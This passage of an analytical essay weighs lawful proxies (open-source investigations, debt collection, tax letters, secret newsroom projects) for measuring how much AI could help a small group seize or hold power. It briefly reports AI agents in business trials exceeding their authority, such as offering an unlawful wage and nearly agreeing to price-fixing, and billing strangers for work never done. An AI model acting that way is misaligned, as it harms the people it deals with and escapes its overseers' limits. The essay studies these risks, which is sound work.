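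Enforceable contracts are probably the most important part. A company can pay a stranger in advance because a court can order the stranger to deliver the goods or return the money, and the possibility of a lawsuit is usually enough. An illegal group can't sue without exposing itself, so it has to deal with people it trusts, such as relatives and old comrades, or make its partners too afraid to cheat. This limits how many partners it can have unless it uses threats, and then it needs somebody to carry them out.

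Suppose a company needs 100 clerks, and AI reduces that to 20. An illegal group doing the same work also needs 30 people to collect debts and punish cheats, and AI can't replace any of them. Its headcount falls from 130 to 50, a factor of 2.6 compared with the company's 5. Using the company as a proxy therefore overstates how much AI would help the illegal group, because the company can rely on the courts for the work those 30 people do.

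A company can also hire and dismiss people openly. An AI manager at a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The manager had forgotten the policy it had written, and the shop was still losing money a month later, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. But the shop could openly hire a replacement, whereas a covert group can't advertise its vacancies and anyone it dismisses leaves knowing its secrets.

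The law restricts companies as well. In Project Vend, the agents nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, a kind of deal that the United States has banned since 1958. The shop agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard against shoplifters, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's legal minimum. An illegal group could ignore these rules, so an experiment that uses a lawful company as a proxy may understate what such a group could do with AI's advice.

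A head of state who is dismantling democracy from within keeps most of the legal support that a company has. The treasury still pays salaries, ministries recruit openly, and courts enforce government contracts. A company is therefore a much better proxy for an executive coup than for a conspiracy by outsiders.

### Is AI worth more to an illegal group?

AI may be worth more to an illegal group than to a lawful company because the group can't safely hire. Suppose a job takes ten clerks without AI and four with it, an uplift ratio of 2.5. A company that adopts AI saves six salaries, but it could have done the job anyway. A group with only four trusted members, which may be unable to recruit more at any wage, could do 40% of the job without AI and all of it with AI. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it understates AI's value to the group. The group also avoids bringing in six people who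 could leak its plans.

On the other hand, banks and technology providers may cut the group off. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a small example, in which an agent sent so many unsolicited emails that email providers blocked it. The agent then used Stripe to bill strangers for work it hadn't done. Such invoices totaled $12,431 across the seven models, none of which earned any revenue.

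A company that loses a supplier can find another or go to court, whereas an illegal group that depends on AI could suddenly fall back to 40% of its capacity if it lost access. If it had a 10% chance of losing access each month, its chance of keeping access for a year would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. Model refusals would make AI even less useful to the group. The group could avoid AI providers by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but it would still need some way to move money.

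AI agents that are easy to deceive would also harm an illegal group more than a lawful company. In Project Vend, an employee persuaded the shop agent, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. A company can often recover money lost to such a trick through the courts, which a covert group can't use.

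Which effect is larger probably depends on the work. A group can sort documents on its own computers without a bank or a supplier, so a company trial is likely to understate how useful AI is to the group for that task. The trial is more likely to overstate AI's usefulness for buying vehicles or paying hundreds of people.

Experimenters could test both effects by withholding some of a company's advantages, which is lawful if everyone agrees to the rules. For example, teams of five could run identical small businesses that prepare documents for customers. Some teams could hire freelancers openly, while others could use only people they already knew. The experimenter could also switch off some teams' AI access without warning in three weeks out of ten. The results might look like this:

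| Orders completed per week | Open hiring | Acquaintances only | Acquaintances only, AI interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| With AI | 150 | 120 | 96 |
| Uplift ratio | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The last column assumes that a team that loses AI for a week completes only 40 orders, fewer than a team that never had AI, because it has organized its work around the tool. With these invented numbers, results from the ordinary company would understate AI's usefulness to a group that can't hire, even after accounting for the interruptions. The ratio would fall below 1.5 only if AI were unavailable in more than 56% of weeks.

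## Open-source investigations

Open-source investigators regularly find out who a stranger is or where that person has been, using material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as photographs, videos, social media posts, satellite images and public records. Companies rarely need to do this. Many investigators work for the press or human rights groups, but a secret police force could use the same methods on a government's critics. Open-source investigation is therefore a much better proxy for intelligence gathering than running a campaign or a company.

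### Tracing a missile launcher

A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014. Photographs and videos soon appeared online that seemed to show a Buk missile launcher moving through territory held by Russian-backed separatists. The investigative group Bellingcat tried to determine where each image was taken, a task called geolocation. Investigators compare the buildings, roads and other features in a picture with satellite images and other photographs until only one place fits.

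Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) confirmed where each image was taken. Together, the images showed the launcher travelling from Donetsk to Snizhne just before the crash and later leaving the area with one missile missing, according to Big Think. Russia's Defence Ministry had published satellite images that supported a rival explanation, but the expert analysis in Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) found them too heavily manipulated to count as evidence. Others had proposed a launch site near the village of Zaroshchenske, but none of the residents journalists later interviewed could remember a launch, according to Hromadske.

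Large newsroom collaborations often depend on leaked files, but Bellingcat (2016) excluded confidential sources, even secret witness interviews, so that the public could check its evidence. The Moscow Times reports that the official criminal investigation also placed the missile launch in a field south of Snizhne and listed about 100 people implicated in moving and firing the missile. These findings are good support for Bellingcat's account, but they may not be fully independent of it, because Bellingcat had given the investigators unpublished material.

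The 2016 report combined two years of research, according to Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat*. Big Think describes the group as small, but the work also drew on other researchers and on the people who had filmed the launcher. This makes it hard to estimate how many hours the work took or to compare the group with an intelligence service.

In an intelligence service, image analysts would work out where the photographs were taken, other analysts would compare conflicting accounts, and clerks would keep files on the people involved. Bellingcat did some of all three jobs, but it didn't tap telephones or arrest anyone.

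### Ten balloons

Two American contests tested whether a few organizers could get strangers to search for them. On December 5, 2009, the US military's research agency, DARPA, moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the country. It offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did so in 8 hours and 52 minutes. DARPA (2011) regarded the contest as a surveillance problem that would have been nearly impossible to solve with conventional intelligence methods.

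The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days earlier. As Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain, it recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours by paying for recruits as well as for sightings. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, the person who had invited the finder $1,000, the person who had invited the inviter $500, and so on. In a chain of *n* people that ended with the finder, the person in position *k* received

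$$\frac{\$4{,}000}{2^{\,n-k+1}}$$

The finder of a balloon received $2,000, and each person further up the recruitment chain received half as much as the person they had recruited, so the payments for one balloon could never exceed $4,000 in total. Rewarding only the finder would have encouraged people to keep quiet, since every new recruit would have been a rival. Under MIT's scheme, even someone abroad could earn money by recruiting the right person. A finder could have cheated by inventing two recruits and claiming $3,500 instead of $2,000, but Pickard and colleagues saw no sign that anyone succeeded in this.

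Each member recruited 0.8 new people on average, so a chain that began with one person would typically have ended at about five. The team reached thousands because 845 separate chains had started. A plotter who copied the scheme would need similar publicity, which would ruin a coup but not a government's open offer of rewards for information.

MIT received more than 200 reports of balloons, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate, according to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*. MIT News gives a lower error rate, saying that about half of the reports contained inaccurate data, some of it planted by rival teams. The organizers sorted the reports by hand. Real witnesses described the same place in slightly different ways, while fake reports tended to be identical. One report of a balloon in Florida came from a computer near Los Angeles. According to Scientific American, many fake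 photographs lacked the DARPA banner, which the agency hadn't announced, and one was a picture from DARPA's own website altered to show a balloon over Brown University.

The runner-up, a team from Georgia Tech, found nine balloons. It promised its winnings to charity and telephoned witnesses and nearby businesses to confirm sightings. A group of information schools found six balloons, five of them by searching public posts and rival teams' websites, so its work was the closest to that of a surveillance staff.

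MIT's small team needed thousands of helpers in the balloon contest, which is sometimes taken as proof of what a few people can do. Unlike members of a conspiracy, hardly any of these helpers mattered individually. The balloons stood in public and several people usually reported each one, so one person's refusal to help usually changed nothing. Refusal protects society much less when the task is to report something that many people can see.

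### Five people in marked shirts

The Tag Challenge, a harder contest funded by the US State Department, took place on March 31, 2012. Volunteers played five jewel thieves in New York, Washington, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. The organizers released one photograph of each at 8 a.m. local time, and teams had 12 hours to find and photograph them. The winning team found three, although none of its members lived in any of the five cities. It found two in about seven hours and the third in 11, according to Route Fifty (2012).

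In *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*, the winners, Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, describe a simpler reward scheme than MIT's. A finder would get $500 and the finder's recruiter $100. Recruiters would also get $1 for each person who signed up, up to 2,000 people in total. The scheme could cost at most $5,000, the prize for finding all five.

Strangers also made many of the decisions about whom to ask. In *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) analysed where messages about the contest went and estimated that, in the most urgent period, about one in three was deliberately aimed at someone likely to be useful rather than sent to everyone the sender knew.

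False reports were less of a problem than in 2009 because the winners received few submissions. The winners compared each face with the official photograph, questioned the sender and checked a code on the target's shirt. But their opponents were more aggressive. One rival copied the organizers' Twitter account, apparently to intercept sightings, and somebody sent the winners four copies of a computer program, possibly a virus, presented as photographs.

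Rahwan and colleagues' conclusion that people can find anyone "who isn't particularly hiding" within 12 hours is too strong, since searchers never found two of the five targets. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The targets also wore marked shirts and followed a planned route through busy places.

Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) review ten such contests in *Impossible by Conventional Means*. They treat misinformation and sabotage as essential features rather than accidents, and call for open contests on the use of AI in society. As a proxy for a power grab, these contests have an advantage over hacking trials without defenders, because rivals oppose each other without being told to.

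### How well AI locates photographs

Neither contest involved modern AI, but Bellingcat has tested AI models on geolocation since June 2025. In the first 500 tests, a ChatGPT model did best, and the image-search tool Google Lens beat most of the other models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Two months later, another model ranked first.

For the latest round of tests, described in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and several placed at least 10 within one kilometre. Under specific conditions, the models narrowed down a location faster than a person could, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

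Locating an image to within 25 kilometres leaves nearly 2,000 square kilometres to search, 625 times as much as locating it to within one kilometre. That area could contain an entire city, so a result that looks impressive on a map may be useless for finding a person. GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where street-level images come from, gives almost the same score for an error of 500 metres as for one of 5 kilometres. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a score that gives equal credit for every tenfold reduction in error. The game's score alone could make AI look as good as an expert when it had only found the right town.

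Comparisons between models and people depend heavily on which people are chosen. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that move through street-level images against six volunteers, who played 380 rounds in total. It concludes that leading models do better than non-experts, but the average error of individual volunteers ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres. Anthropic compared its models with a stronger group, GeoGuessr players, and described the models as approaching "superhuman" ability on outdoor photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also found that models could do some intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

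These comparisons set AI against people, or one model against another, so they don't measure uplift. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, expects AI to make the work faster without taking it over. He compares the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since somebody still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is reassuring about investigators' jobs but less so for the argument about helpers, because if each analyst works five times as fast, a secret police force needs only a fifth as many analysts for the same work.

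AI is less reliable at verifying a whole claim about a photograph than at identifying its location. Columbia Journalism Review describes an experiment in which models were better at identifying where a photograph was taken than when, and worst at naming the photographer. A model that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too, because it built on its first mistake. Testing location alone would therefore make AI look more useful than it would be for a full investigation.

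### Linking accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web access could work out who had written a set of anonymized posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

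Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues write that the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but this is an estimate, since they didn't time investigators on the same profiles. If a person needs three hours per profile, examining 100,000 profiles would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 people. At the rate in the study, the agent would name somebody for about 74,000 of the profiles, and checking each name for ten minutes would be a year's work for about six people. If those assumptions held, AI would replace 144 of the 150 staff for this task, though it would miss many people whom investigators might find.

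Real targets would be harder to identify, because people who link to their own LinkedIn profile probably don't care much about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their success rate too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should generalize better, because a well-calibrated system shouldn't guess wrongly more often on an average profile.

Even if they are right about wrong guesses, the share of correct names could fall sharply, because all 338 people had a public identity that the agent could find. For example, the agent might be given 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people it could identify. If it names 67% of those 100 correctly and makes a wrong guess on 7% of all 1,000, it produces 67 correct names and 70 wrong ones. A newspaper could not publish such a list, but a secret police force that wanted to frighten people might still use it.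 Scoring a proxy by a journalist's standard of accuracy could therefore understate how useful AI would be to a regime willing to accuse innocent people.

### Answers that can be checked

This proxy is attractive mainly because researchers can know the right answer. They can check whether a balloon is in the park, and the photographer knows where a picture was taken. With attack plans, a panel has to guess whether the work would have succeeded. Researchers can also calculate an uplift ratio, for example from the share of photographs located to within a kilometre.

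Researchers can only score AI on cases that somebody has already solved, and those are likely to be the easier ones. The launcher could be traced because people photographed it along its route. A secret meeting may leave nothing online for anyone to find, even with AI. Tests built from solved cases could therefore make AI look more useful than it would be across a secret police force's whole workload.

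Results also become outdated quickly. A trial of photograph-checking that began with the models available in June 2025 would have been out of date by August, so experimenters should keep the photographs private and repeat the test with newer models.

### When the proxy becomes the harm

The main difficulty is that finding a willing volunteer takes nearly the same skill as finding a dissident. A closer match between the proxy and the real operation improves construct validity, but it also makes the experiment more dangerous. Someone could turn this proxy into the real operation just by entering a different name, whereas the team working with harmless bacteria in Nevada would have needed a different ingredient to make a weapon.

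The balloon contest shows how easily researchers can end up investigating a private individual. A rival team accidentally revealed a balloon sighting and then tried to disguise its location. To find the balloon, the information schools' team worked out who had posted the report and roughly where that person lived. MIT sent its data for human-subjects review only after the contest, but a planned experiment would need that review beforehand.

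Lermen and colleagues were more careful. They did not try to identify genuinely anonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit, and they withheld the agent and its exact instructions. But they also ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, from a set that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that it identified nine of them. This was the most realistic part of the study because the scientists were real people who had not revealed their names, which also makes it hard to call the task a proxy.

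Governments already use AI for surveillance. Anthropic (2026) lists surveillance among the kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of the surveillance cases involved models less capable than Anthropic's best, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), and Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models. These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how many analysts AI replaced, so experiments could still be informative. Researchers would have to weigh that knowledge against the risk of publishing a better method. They could reduce the risk by reporting success rates and hours saved but not the procedure.

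Three substitutes avoid investigating people against their will. The simplest is to recruit people who agree to be found, as the Tag Challenge did. Volunteers leave real traces, but people with the most to hide are the least likely to sign up, so the experiment would overstate AI's usefulness against a careful dissident. The volunteers' friends and relatives also appear in the search results without having consented. The experimenter could restrict teams to material that each volunteer had approved, but then the teams would no longer have to find it.

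Fictional records remove that problem. An experimenter could invent a town and write its residents' posts, tax files and telephone records, including types of data that no researcher could lawfully obtain about real people. The drawback is that the experimenter decides which clues exist. If an AI model writes the records, they may be unusually easy for another model to read, and invented people may be more consistent than real ones, both of which would inflate the measured uplift.

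Closed historical cases offer real evidence and a known outcome. A team could receive the images of the missile launcher and try to reconstruct its route. But Bellingcat's reports have been online for a decade, so a model may have learned the answer in training, and a participant could find it with one search. Unpublished case files would avoid this problem, but a study could use them only if the people in them were dead or had consented. Old cases also contain fewer digital traces than a present-day target would leave, which could make AI look less useful than it would be against such a target.

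### What a state would add

An experiment that perfectly reproduced Bellingcat's work would still leave out much of what makes a secret police force effective. A government can order a telephone company to name the owner of an account, so it doesn't need AI to guess. Lermen and colleagues cite research, done long before current language models, in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile-phone records. An experiment that uses public data therefore probably overstates how much AI would help a state with such records identify one person.

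An experimenter could test this in the invented town. Suppose 40 residents belong to a fictional smuggling ring, and teams of five try to identify them. The results might look like this:

| Members identified | Public posts only | Posts, telephone and tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 30 |
| With AI | 25 | 34 |
| Uplift ratio | 2.5 | 1.1 |

In this example, the open-source version greatly overstates AI's value to a state. It could instead understate that value if the state's files were too large for five people to read. Teams without AI might then find only 12 members even with those files, and the ratio would rise to 2.8. The size of the archive would matter as much as its contents, so the experimenter should vary both. The experimenter should also count wrong accusations separately, because a team could otherwise get credit for finding all 40 members by naming everyone in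 town.

Informants are harder to imitate in a proxy task. MIT's balloon spotters were like paid informants, but they reported on balloons and did not have to betray a friend. Someone who informs on a colleague has to be recruited, reassured and sometimes threatened. AI could help sort the tips, including false ones, but an investigation limited to public posts provides little evidence of whether AI could obtain them.

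People who know that the police are looking for them also change their behaviour. They may stop posting, use borrowed telephones or leave false clues. Open-source work involves some deception, but less evasion, because most people in public photographs don't know that anyone is studying them. Rivals in the balloon contest planted false reports, and the Flight 17 investigation had to deal with altered satellite images. An experimenter could pay some volunteers a bonus for every day they remain unidentified, and compare uplift on them with uplift on volunteers who take no precautions, although a bonus would motivate evasion much less than fear of prison does.

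Open-source investigators also stop once they have a name. Bellingcat identified people and passed material to the official investigators, who had to decide whether to charge the suspects. A secret police force would have to detain or threaten the people it identified, so AI that produced names faster would give its officers more of this work.

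## Debt collection and tax enforcement

Debt collectors and tax officials usually start with a person's name, which is what open-source investigators work to find. Their work is the nearest lawful match for everyday coercion because they have to get money from people who don't want to pay. Coercion has three parts: finding the person, making a believable threat, and carrying it out if the person refuses.

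| Part | Debt collection | Tax enforcement | What a secret police force adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the person | Choosing which late borrowers to call | Spotting firms that haven't filed | Searching for people in hiding |
| Making the threat | Warning of late fees, a bad credit record or a lawsuit | Warning of audits and penalties | Threatening prison or violence |
| Carrying it out | Suing the borrower | Auditing and fining the firm | Arresting or beating people without a fair trial |

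### Human and AI callers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) compared human and AI callers at a large online lender in China. The average overdue payment was about $160. Callers warned of the consequences of not paying and pressed for a promise to pay. The AI was a scripted system that predated the spread of language models. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered in an obviously synthetic voice.

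The lender had the AI permanently handle nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, but passed larger debts to people by the sixth day. This rule created a natural experiment, because borrowers just below and just above the limit should be alike in other ways. The lender also ran a randomized trial on borrowers with larger debts who were late for the second time. Half of them heard only from people, and the other half heard from the AI for four days and then from people.

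The table shows how far repayments fell short of those in the comparison group, in percentage points of the overdue amount.

| Time since the due date | AI permanently (small debts) | AI for four days, then people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 | 9 |
| 30 days | 9 | 0.8 |
| About a year | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomized trial, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5 and fell to 2 points by day 10, once people had taken over. The first column understates the early gap, because the AI also made the first calls on some debts above the limit.

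Choi and colleagues conclude that AI is substantially less effective than people at collecting debts. But the lender employed more than 2,000 callers, and on small debts the AI alone eventually collected about 95% as much as they did. Someone who wanted to operate without 2,000 helpers might gladly accept collecting 5% less.

That reading may overstate the AI's effect, because every group received calls and many borrowers would have paid anyway. Suppose borrowers would repay 80% of what they owe without any calls, 90% with AI calls and 95% with human calls. AI calls would then add only two-thirds as much repayment as human calls. Speed also matters more to a plotter than to a lender, because a junta that needs civil servants at work the morning after a coup can't wait a year for them to comply. On day 2 of the randomized trial, borrowers called by the AI had repaid a third less than those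 called by humans.

### Promises to a machine

To find out why the AI did worse, Choi and colleagues examined the first call that each borrower answered. Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They also broke more of the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine and less discomfort about letting one down.

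The evidence for this is suggestive. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a person and made none. With the AI, the difference was 13 points. However, borrowers chose whether to promise, so the human and AI callers may have received promises from different kinds of people.

The AI also mislabelled some calls. A research assistant who read 200 transcripts found no promise in 16 of the 100 calls that the AI had counted as promises, and a promise in 5 of the 100 others. If mislabelled borrowers who had promised paid at the same rate as other borrowers who had promised, and the same was true of those who hadn't, correcting the errors would raise the 13 points to about 16. Mislabelling therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

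A survey experiment supports the idea that people feel less shame with machines. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 Europeans read a scripted call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI assistant. Participants felt more judged by the human (2.40 versus 2.09 on a five-point scale) but trusted the information equally. The participants owed nothing, and two of the three researchers work for a collection company.

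Human callers also made more use of a harsher tactic. In the first days, they called the "emergency contacts" borrowers had named, typically parents and colleagues, much more often than the AI did. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall relative to human callers through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 after it. Choi and colleagues infer that calling contacts is a powerful strategy, but the lender had also upgraded the AI in late 2021, which could explain part of the narrowing. If the tactic does work, some of the human callers' advantage came from a rule about whom to call, and a secret police force could easily have an AI system call a dissident's parents.

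Borrowers first called by the AI were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and they were still missing payments more often a year later. When the first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, the repayment shortfall disappeared within days or weeks. But those calls also worked much better than the AI's, so the lasting damage may come from a very poor first call rather than from the use of AI.

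### Newer AI collectors

Searches up to December 2026 found no randomized trial that measured how much borrowers repay when a language model calls them, so the results from 2021 and 2022 can't establish how well current AI would do.

In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models as debt collectors. Another AI model played the debtors, who were based on 1,000 real conversations and differed in temper and legal knowledge. Most of the collectors reached an agreement less than 75% of the time, although GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so 89% of the time. Many gave large discounts to get an agreement. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models concede more than human negotiators.

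This softness would make these models poor enforcers, but it may not last. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to value both the money recovered and the debtor's experience, and it performed about as well as GPT-4o. A regime could instead train a model to value only obedience.

Companies report better results from live use. Parloa's *Debt collection* (2026) reports that 66% of debtors made a payment commitment to its AI agents, compared with 51% for human agents. That would reverse the Chinese finding, but Parloa sells the agents, and the comparison means little if the AI received the easier cases. In live tests of five customer-service agents, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) found the widest gap between AI and human experts in debt management, at 23.6 points on a customer-satisfaction score. The other four agents came within about 10 points. However,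 satisfaction scores don't measure repayment, and a collector who is good at recovering debts may still annoy people.

The South African company Nutun has an AI debt collector, Zoey, that made more than 1.8 million calls in one month (Cline, 2026, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*). Nutun's chief analytics officer estimated that in one day Zoey would attempt about 90,000 calls and talk for 230 hours. If a human collector talks for four hours a day, that equals the talk time of about 58 people. But it averages about nine seconds per call, so most calls probably reached nobody or ended almost at once. Nutun says Zoey adds to its workforce rather than replacing it (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*).

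PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) describes how lenders now use AI to handle requests for more time or smaller payments, while staff review the cases in which a borrower still can't afford the terms.

AI voices do well when the other person wants the call to succeed. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with 70,000 job applicants in which those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer from the human recruiters who made the decisions. An experimenter who used job interviews or election campaigns as a proxy for coercion could therefore overstate how useful AI would be for coercion.

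### Choosing targets and sending threats

AI can also help choose which debtors to call. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) reports a Dutch trial with 7,839 borrowers in which either collection officers or an algorithm decided whom to call. The same human team made the calls for both groups. The algorithm's choices brought in more repayments with fewer calls, partly because it found useful signals in collectors' notes. A secret police force keeps similar notes, so AI might help it decide whom to pressure even if officers still deliver the threats. But all of these borrowers were already on a list, so the trial didn't test whether AI could find people who hide.

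Tax offices can increase compliance with little labour by sending letters that threaten enforcement. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) describes an experiment with 12,000 small businesses, run with Indonesia's tax authority. Each business received either no letter or a letter about enforcement, tax information, or the public services that taxes pay for. All three letters improved compliance, but the enforcement letter worked best and substantially increased the number of businesses that filed returns.

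The information letter is a necessary comparison because a threatening letter also serves as a reminder. Only the enforcement letter's additional effect can come from the threat. In Australia, the threat may have added nothing. *Trying to Make a Good First Impression* compared a welcome letter for first-time taxpayers with a standard letter about penalties and found surprisingly similar effects. New taxpayers may simply not have known what to do, whereas a dissident usually knows what the government wants.

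Neither experiment used AI, and a small office can print 12,000 letters without it. AI could help more by tailoring each letter or answering the replies. But the threat is believable only because auditors and courts can enforce it. Suppose a tax office threatens 12,000 firms but can audit only 120. If 100 firms defy it, the office can audit them all, but if 6,000 do, each has only a 2% chance of being audited and the threat stops working. A few enforcers can control many people only while most people expect the others to obey, much as soldiers in a coup watch one another before choosing a side.

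### Carrying out the threat

A Chinese lender can sue a borrower who has money but refuses to pay. If the borrower ignores the judgment, the court adds them to a national blacklist, which bars them from flying or buying property. Choi and colleagues mention this only as background, but this punishment needs few enforcers because an airline's booking system can handle much of the enforcement. A government could use the same kind of list against its critics. Debt collection is therefore a reasonable proxy for administrative punishment, as long as the people who run the blacklist, the banks and the airlines keep cooperating.

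Courts also protect the people they punish. In the United States, a creditor can ask for a default judgment when a borrower doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and court staff should check the request first. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students with 80 minutes of training reviewed real types of debt cases, checking, for example, whether the creditor had sued too late. A trial like this can measure how AI changes the work of court staff who review cases, but a secret police force would want to remove such reviewers altogether, so it would gain nothing from AI that made their work faster.

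### Does a borrower resemble a frightened citizen?

In the Chinese experiments, people responded differently to the two kinds of caller, even though both called for the same lender and were backed by the same penalties. This shows that the messenger can matter even when the threat is the same, which is relevant to how critics of a dictatorship respond to threats. The stakes differ greatly, however, because a critic may fear for their life, while a borrower can hang up, complain to a regulator or wait to be sued.

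The AI's disadvantage would probably matter less under serious threat. If the AI did worse because people feel little moral duty towards a machine, the gap should shrink when they obey from fear, since few people feel they owe the secret police anything. Debt collection would then understate how useful AI would be to a feared regime. The AI's early shortfall was generally larger on larger debts, but this doesn't settle whether fear would shrink it, because a larger debt is harder to pay as well as riskier to refuse.

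Legal limits on collectors push the error in the same direction. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) explains that US law presumes harassment when a collector calls more than seven times in seven days. The Chinese AI called late borrowers almost twice a day for a year, about double that limit, and its persistence may explain why it gained on the human callers after the first month. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built an AI collector for Thailand that can't improvise a threat because it can speak only sentences its client has approved, but a regime could approve any threats it wanted.

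A regime could also hide the fact that its caller is a machine, although EU law forbids this. Choi and colleagues cite a sales experiment in which an AI caller's success rate fell by 80% when it identified itself as a machine at the start. Concealment might not work for long, because people could come to assume that every caller is a machine. Human callers would then become somewhat less effective too.

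Researchers could test part of the objection by varying how serious the lawful consequences are. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024), in *How to Improve Small Firms’ Payroll Tax Compliance?*, told firms that their chance of an audit was 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%. An experimenter could combine truthful announcements like these with calls from AI or from people. The results might look like this:

| Firms that pay within a week | 1% chance of audit | 60% chance of audit |
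|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 20% | 50% |
| Letter and AI call | 30% | 68% |
| Letter and human call | 40% | 70% |

With these invented numbers, the AI adds half as much as human callers when the threat is weak and 90% as much when it is strong. That pattern would suggest ordinary debt collection understates AI's usefulness for making threats. But a likely prison sentence is a much stronger threat than a likely audit, so the pattern might not hold there.

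### Police and military exercises

No lawful job consists of hurting people for opposing the government, so this kind of violence has no lawful proxy and researchers can only imitate it. Some lawful work does involve physical force, such as when police officers arrest suspects or bailiffs evict tenants, but experimenters may not choose at random whom the police arrest.

An exercise could at least cover the physical side of enforcement. For example, 300 volunteers could try to enter a guarded building, with a payment for each one who gets inside. The experimenter would compare three groups: ten guards directed by an AI system that watches the cameras, ten guards without the system, and 50 guards without it. This would give a first estimate of how many guards AI can replace, which the other proxies don't measure.

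The volunteers would know that nobody would shoot them, which might make them bolder than a real crowd. They might also be less determined, because they would have no cause to fight for. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

The guards would have no reason to refuse their orders, so the exercise, like compiling files on volunteers, would understate what a leader gains by replacing people with machines. An experimenter could include an order that broke the exercise's rules and count who objected, but people risk nothing by objecting in a game. Convincing soldiers that an unlawful order was real would be dangerous, and a future plotter could learn whom to leave out from a record of who had refused.

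## Secret newsroom projects and hostile takeovers

Some lawful work has to stay hidden from an opponent until it is nearly finished. Reporters hide an investigation from the people they are investigating, and a company hides a takeover bid from its target. Researchers could use such work to measure how much having fewer people reduces leaks, an effect the other proxies mostly leave out.

### Nearly 400 reporters

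In early 2015 an anonymous source offered the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung the internal files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies for wealthy clients. The leak grew to 11.5 million documents. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit in Washington, and on April 3, 2016 more than 100 news outlets began publishing the resulting stories, known as the Panama Papers.

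*When the Weakest Link is Strong* (McGregor, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) examines how so many people kept the project secret. It draws on interviews with five people who had shaped the project's security and on ICIJ's survey of 118 participating journalists. ICIJ had only 12 employees, but the core group grew from about 100 people in September 2015 to nearly 400 at publication.

ICIJ started with its own members, who can join only if several existing members support them. These members could bring in colleagues but had to make them follow the rules. Marina Walker Guevara, its deputy director at the time, recalls in ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world* telling each new partner not to discuss the work with spouses, friends or parents. In *The Panama Papers*, Obermaier and Obermayer (2024) list other rules they explained to newcomers every week. Reporters had to encrypt their messages,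 leave no digital traces and keep government bodies out until the team was ready to publish.

ICIJ had sent out hard drives in earlier projects, but this time it kept the documents on servers it controlled. Reporters searched the files on one website and discussed them on another, and each login required a second proof of identity, eventually from a smartphone app. ICIJ could limit downloads, and it warned reporters not to put documents into outside services such as Google Translate.

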